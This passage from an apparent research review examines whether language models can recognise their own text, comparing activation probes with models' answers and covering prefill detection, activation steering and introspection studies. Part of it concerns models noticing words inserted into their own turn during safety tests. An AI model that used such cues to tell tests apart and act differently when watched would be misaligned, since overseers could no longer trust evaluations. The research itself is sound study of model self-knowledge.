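An experiment can separate the effects of authorship and role by placing both own text and other text in both the assistant's and the user's turns. *From Simulation to Enaction* did this for output entropy and found that own text and the assistant's turn each lowered it. A self-versus-other probe should take both classes from the same role. If own texts are in the assistant's turn and other texts are in the user's, the probe can reach an AUROC of 1 from the role label alone.

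### Words inserted into the model's own turn

Prefilling reverses the design by putting someone else's words under the "assistant" label. Developers use it in safety tests, for example to see whether a model continues a harmful action that it appears to have begun. The inserted words differ from what the model would have written, so a probe can again use the text to identify the source.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, report AUROCs for a related task. They took existing conversations, replaced one assistant message in some of them, and asked 14 models how likely a given message was to have a different source from the other assistant messages. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.58, while GPT-4o (0.43) and GPT-4.1 Mini (0.34) did worse than chance (0.5). The original messages came from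 public datasets, so a model could do well by noticing a change of style without recognising any text as its own.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted the start of an answer, some hidden-style reasoning or a whole earlier reply that contradicted a preference the model had stated consistently. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and none of its genuine messages. For yes-or-no answers, these rates give AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.68. The models also used accidental cues. In one set of transcripts, removing invisible markup that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages changed how often models disowned them.

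*From Simulation to Enaction* tested whether a model compares an inserted opening with what it had intended to say. For example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". They took these openings from the model's own answers to more specific requests, such as one to describe haggis, so the model had written the words in response to a different prompt. They told the model that its answers had a 50% chance of starting with inserted text and asked at the end of each answer whether that one did.

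In five domains (food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology), the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. For each token it reads, a model stores vectors called keys and values, which attention uses to draw on earlier text. The researchers replaced the stored vectors for the general request with those for the specific one and left the answer unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" fell to 0.16 for elements and below 0.01 in the other four domains. It also fell when they made the replacement after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it.

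The reverse replacement made the model call its own uninterrupted answer "prefilled" in all eight domains tested. That count includes any domain where the replacement worked at some point in the answer. Replacing the vectors from the first generated token worked in only five. The detection test used five domains chosen because short insertions reliably triggered detection in them.

The paper interprets the replaced vectors as the model's stored intention, but they also contain the request. "Haggis is" is a natural way to start an answer about haggis, but an abrupt way to answer a request to think of any food. The model may therefore have checked whether the answer fitted the request, which another reader could also do. Still, the results show that the model's verdict depends on more than the words of the answer.

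### Changing the activations and nothing else

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, kept both the words and the labels fixed. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called the reply an accident. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, it did so less often when he added a vector representing the forced word to its activations on the original sentence. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no such effect. He also ran a control with vectors for unrelated words.

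Lindsey's added vector changes the model's activations but not the transcript, so the text can't explain the change in the answers. Because text and activations usually change together, this intervention is better evidence than any AUROC on unmodified activations that a model uses its earlier internal state when it judges whether a reply was its own.

The ability is unreliable. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that he might add a concept to its activations, and the model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this experiment on open models and found that the results depended heavily on the prompt, although some detection remained after the controls. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the detection signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared in the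 middle layers and weakened in the final ones, so a probe at an earlier layer may detect more than the model's answers show.

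## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe with a high AUROC can decode a text's source from the model's activations, but the model's answers may not reflect that source, and the direction the probe uses may not cause those answers.

A probe can perfectly separate the model's own text from other text using information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Suppose an activation has only two entries, a and b. Entry a is 1 for the model's own text and −1 for other text, and the model's answer depends only on b. A probe on this activation has an AUROC of 1, whatever b contains. If b is unrelated to who wrote the text, the model's answers have an AUROC of 0.5. If b tracks length and the model's own texts are longer, the answers separate the texts too, but changing a still doesn't change the answers.

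Ardoin and colleagues' near-perfect AUROCs on BBC summaries come from a classifier fitted to the models' activations, not from the models' answers. They support only the claim that a text's source can be decoded from the activations, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that language models can reliably distinguish their own output from human writing.

### Probes and answers on the same texts

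Laubrock compared probes with answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions: Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The task was to tell human text from AI text, not self from other. None of the six models wrote the test texts, so a model could answer every question correctly without recognising anything as its own. The texts came from three German collections:

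- 300 chat messages by students, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words because the human and AI messages differed considerably in length.
- 103 newspaper segments. A local journalist wrote 38 of them, and GPT-5.4 wrote 65 using facts from the journalist's articles.
- 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half of them from the textbooks and half by ChatGPT.

His probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last position of the prompt. For the main comparison, he probed each network at a fixed two thirds of its depth, so that picking the best layer could not inflate the results. He tested the probes by ten-fold cross-validation with a grouped split. When he shuffled the labels within groups, the average AUROC fell to 0.50.

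For comparison, he trained classifiers on counts of words and word pairs, short character sequences, and 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. He also trained a probe on the average input embedding, the vector a model assigns to each token before the first layer. The table converts his d′ values to AUROC and gives medians across models for the probes and for the answers, which all respond to the same plain prompt.

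| Score | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.89 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Probes | 0.83 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| Answers, base models | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Answers, post-trained models | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The probes separated the texts well in every collection, while the models' answers were mostly near chance or below. On the chats, the median post-trained model ranked a human message as more AI-like than an AI message in about 69% of pairs. Word counts separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, and on the chats the input embeddings, taken before the network processes the text, gave an AUROC of 0.85. In their answers, the models therefore failed to use ordinary cues of vocabulary and style rather than hidden knowledge about authorship.

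The pilot test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap between verdicts and confidence ratings. Both models called few of their own messages AI-written, although Opus's ratings separated AI from human messages fairly well. GPT-5.4's ratings separated them less well, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the prompt. Both models were judging whether an AI had written each message, so their ratings don't measure self-recognition.

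### What post-training changed

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56. The average d′ fell in all six model families, and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text collection. The mean over the 18 combinations went from 0.09 to −0.25, or from an AUROC of about 0.52 to 0.43. The answers thus went from near chance to slightly below chance, and most models therefore had no working ability to lose. The clearest exception was Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, where the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.69.

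The decline averaged 0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations declined with all three.

Labelled examples in the prompt partly corrected the models' answers. With 16 examples, d′ rose reliably in 12 of the 17 conditions Laubrock tested, although the post-trained model still had a lower d′ than its base model in all five direct comparisons. So part of the problem was that the models associated the wrong properties with AI writing, and information in the prompt could change those associations.

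He then looked for where the change occurred, using public checkpoints of Apertus from before and after supervised fine-tuning. He ran one checkpoint on the textbook summaries and replaced some of its activations at layer 16 of 32 with those of the other. The fine-tuned model's answers had an AUROC of 0.49. Replacing its activations for the summary with the base model's gave an AUROC of 0.47, while replacing those for the question and answer cue after the summary gave 0.61, close to the base model's 0.62. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at that depth. In the lower layers of Apertus, but not of OLMo 2, the activations for the summary also accounted for part of the difference.

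These replacements change the model's answers, so they provide causal evidence, which a probe can't. They show that by the middle of the network, the checkpoints differed mostly in how later positions used the text. But each replacement changes whole activations, so the results don't show that the answers depend on the particular direction a probe found.

Because the German texts can't be shared, Laubrock repeated the comparison on public data, asking whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes had an AUROC of 1 in every base model. The Apertus base model's answers had an AUROC of about 0.27, and the OLMo 2 base model's about 0.71. Supervised fine-tuning raised both above 0.99, and the probes' AUROC stayed at 1.

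### Different answers with the same probe AUROC

Laubrock also tested whether training data could determine how a model answers the authorship question. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgements of German news texts. The added judgements had correct labels, random labels, or stereotyped labels that marked the more formal texts as AI-written. A fifth version used the same texts with a question about their topic instead of their authorship. He trained each version three times. The table gives the AUROC of the answers, converted from average d′.

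| Added judgements | Held-out news | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Correct labels | above 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Random labels | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated question | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook summaries but made them worse than chance on the chats. The probes' AUROC hardly changed. On the newspaper segments, it was about 0.99 in the base model and 0.98 to 0.99 after each kind of fine-tuning he probed. On the chats, it was 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.82 to 0.85 after. He did not probe the version with the unrelated question. A researcher could not have used the probes alone to distinguish a model that answers well from one that answers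 at chance.

Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's activations to distinguish human from AI news, then applied it unchanged to the chats. Across the 300 messages, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A word-count classifier trained on the same news had a correlation of 0.32 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. Controlling for the classifier's scores reduced the probe's correlation only from 0.68 to 0.63.

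Training on the correct labels therefore probably taught the model to answer from features that the base model already represented and the news probe also used. This would explain the failure on the chats, which the news probe also ranked the wrong way round. This is the study's best evidence that answers can depend on decoded information, but it is only correlational, because Laubrock didn't edit the probe's direction in the fine-tuned models.

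The training study also doesn't explain why the original post-training lowered the answers' AUROC. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline, but this fine-tuning used about 2% of the original conversations and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

### Answers supplied by a classifier

When models failed to identify their own text, Bai and colleagues told them which systems might have written it, and accuracy barely improved. They take this as evidence of a fundamental limit on self-recognition rather than a flaw in their method. Their test rules out one possible flaw in the prompt, but it can't show whether the models' activations contain information about authorship that doesn't appear in their answers.

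In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information. Laubrock cites the paper under its later title, *From Implicit to Explicit*, as evidence that models encode whether they wrote a text but fail to report it. The paper compares a model's own text with other text, unlike Laubrock's own experiments. Three models of about 8 billion parameters answered questions from HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers, and then judged, one text at a time, whether they had written it.

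For each source, Zhou and colleagues collected the final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt and found the 64 directions that accounted for most of their size. To classify a new text, they measured how much of its activation h lay along the "self" directions and how much along the "other" directions, and chose the source with the larger value. They then edited the activation:

h ← h + 100 · d,

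where d is a vector of length 1 that raises the probability of the answer their classifier had chosen. The table shows the accuracy of the answers before this edit, averaged over the comparisons, and after it for each comparison.

| Model | Before, average | Human | ChatGPT | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.4% | 99.5% | 94.3% | – | 65.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 67.3% | 76.1% | 63.5% | – | 60.0% |
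| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 48.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 86.3% | 72.5% | – |

The edit only makes the model state the classifier's verdict, though the paper describes it as awakening a latent awareness in the model. If the researchers had trained the classifier to detect texts about medicine, the same edit would have made the model "recognise" those texts as its own. The accuracies after editing therefore show how well the classifier decodes the source from the activations, not that the model can use this information. Because the main comparison is with the unedited answers, we also can't tell how well word counts, or another model's activations, would have separated the same texts.

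Converting the final activation h into token probabilities loses very little information, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between activations and answers to loss at this step. The log probabilities are Wh + b minus a constant, where W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Because there are over 100,000 tokens and only a few thousand entries in h, the full set of probabilities generally determines h. Most of the loss comes from looking only at "yes" and "no", which keeps only one comparison out of thousands of dimensions. The authorship information can be present in the other dimensions without affecting that comparison.

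They also found that next-word predictions for different sources became more similar once the prompt asked about authorship. This would happen even if the model lost no information about the source, because every prompt then calls for one of the same two words.

The low accuracies before editing depend partly on Zhou and colleagues' choice to score only the final answers, which a bias towards "no" can distort. Ackerman and Panickssery instead compared the probabilities of "yes". In the individual format, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text in 57.2% to 65.8% of pairs on three of their four datasets, and in 52.3% on DOLLY, which did not differ reliably from chance. The base version scored 48.5% to 50.3%. Zhou and colleagues cite only the base version's results as evidence that models fail in this format.

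### Steering claims of authorship

A stronger test is to change the activations along a decoded direction and see whether the model's answers change. Ackerman and Panickssery provided the first such causal evidence for self-recognition, using Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The researchers began with 734 pairs of model and human texts on which the model had made confident and correct judgements. They then asked the model who wrote each text, offering two answers labelled A and B, and balanced which label meant "self". It chose correctly about 68% of the time. They took the 290 pairs on which it was right about both texts, subtracted the average activation for human text from the average for the model's own text, and scaled the result to a length of 1.

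This difference might also reflect preferences for words such as "yes" or "I". To reduce that effect, they asked the model to output such words in unrelated prompts and computed a nuisance direction u from its activations. They then removed the part of the self-recognition vector v that lay along it:

v ← v − (v · u)u,

where u has a length of 1. To steer the model, they added a multiple of v to its activations, or subtracted it, as it answered. Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16 with multiples of 3 to 6. Adding the vector could make the model claim every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny every text, whoever the author was. Larger multiples were sometimes less effective and could produce incoherent output.

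Steering had little effect on an unrelated task, recognising a person's name. Adding the vector at layer 16 didn't change the answers, but subtracting a large multiple of it changed them modestly. One suggested explanation is that the negative direction means "not self" and so overlaps with negation in general.

Removing the vector's direction from the activations entirely also made the model much less likely to claim authorship. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not to the position where the answer forms, still had a strong effect on the answers, both for single texts and when the model had to choose between two. This suggests that the vector affects how the model reads a text and doesn't merely push the model towards a particular output word.

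These experiments show that the direction controls claims of authorship, but not that the model uses it to distinguish its own text. If steering makes the model claim 100% of its own texts and 100% of human ones, its yes-or-no answers have an AUROC of 0.5, so it separates the texts less well than before. Removing the direction might lower every text's score by the same amount, which would reduce claims of authorship without changing the AUROC. Zhou and colleagues make the related criticism that the vector changes what the model claims without improving its ability to recognise its own text.

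The vector may also reflect the model's verdicts, since the model had judged all 290 pairs correctly. A better test would match the model's own texts with other texts, swap the part of the activation along the vector within each pair, and measure whether the difference in the answers disappears. Li and colleagues did this with the assistant and user labels.

Laubrock points out another limit on steering with an average difference. Suppose the answer's score is roughly a weighted sum of the activation at the position where it forms, g · h plus a constant. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for AI and human text at that position, the average scores for the two classes differ by

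g · (μ₁ − μ₀).

Adding μ₁ − μ₀ to an activation changes its score by exactly the same amount. The steering result therefore adds little to what we already knew from the answers. Across 25 combinations of model, task and layer, the effect of such a shift correlated at 0.91 with the observed difference in the answers.

In six of 17 tests on authorship, pushing a text's activation towards "AI" changed the model's answer more than pushing it along control directions did. In all six, the push made the model more likely to answer "human". A direction that separates two kinds of text can therefore influence the model's answers in the opposite way to what its labels suggest.

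In one example from later work, decodable information had no effect on a model's verdict. In the experiment with inserted openings such as "Haggis is", *From Simulation to Enaction* changed the verdict "prefilled" by replacing the vectors stored for the request. The researchers then split the effect of that replacement into a part along the directions that track surprise and entropy and a part containing everything else. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect.

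The surprise directions do influence the model's confidence in its next token, so the model uses this information in one behaviour but not in the other. This may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery could steer authorship claims even though perplexity barely predicted them. Researchers who say that a model "uses" what a probe finds should therefore specify the behaviour.

### What a low AUROC can miss

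The activations may contain information about the source even if a probe's AUROC is low, because the probe may have been applied in the wrong place. On the textbook summaries, post-training lowered the d′ of Laubrock's probes by 0.90 at the last prompt position in the upper third of Gemma 3 4B's layers. But at the positions of the text itself, probes trained on the base model still worked on the post-trained one with little loss. Probing only the last position would have underestimated what the model represented.

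The probe may also have been trained on the wrong kind of text. Laubrock's probes scored below chance on the chats when trained on news, but had a median AUROC of 0.83 when trained on the chats.

A linear probe can miss information that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a model writes long sentences in formal texts and short ones in casual texts, while people do the opposite. Let a be 1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones, and b be 1 for formal texts and −1 for casual ones. The product ab is then 1 for all the model's texts and −1 for all the human texts. If each source writes equal numbers of formal and casual texts, any weighted sum of a and b is distributed symmetrically around zero for both sources, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model's later layers can compute products, so they could use information the linear probe can't find. A small neural network might find it too, but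 it would need a control task to check for memorisation.

The choice of classifier also affects accuracy on real activations. For Qwen3 8B, Zhou and colleagues' method, which depends on the squares of the activation's entries, averaged 83.3% accuracy. Comparing each activation with the average of each class gave 80.4%, and another way of choosing the directions gave 75.7%.

A probe trained on too few texts can miss even a simple linear difference. Suppose activations have p entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the two class averages are a distance δ apart. The best linear probe then has a d′ of δ. A probe that estimates its direction from n training texts per class also picks up random error in each of the p entries, and its expected d′ is about

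δ² / √(δ² + 2p/n).

With 4,000 entries and a δ of 2, the best possible AUROC is 0.92. A probe trained on limited data would have roughly these values on new texts:

| Training texts per class | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 |

The loss is often smaller in practice, because real activations are correlated and researchers usually regularise their probes. But a study with 100 training texts and 20 test texts per class could easily find no significant separation despite a difference this large.

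A text-only baseline helps researchers interpret a low probe score. If word counts separate the same texts with an AUROC of 0.89 but the probe scores 0.5, the texts clearly differ by source, and researchers should try other layers, positions and kinds of probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent the source. They can also check whether their procedure would detect a signal of known size by adding a small fixed vector to the activations of all the model's own texts before training the probe. If the probe misses that signal too, its low AUROC on the original activations is little evidence that the model doesn't represent the source.
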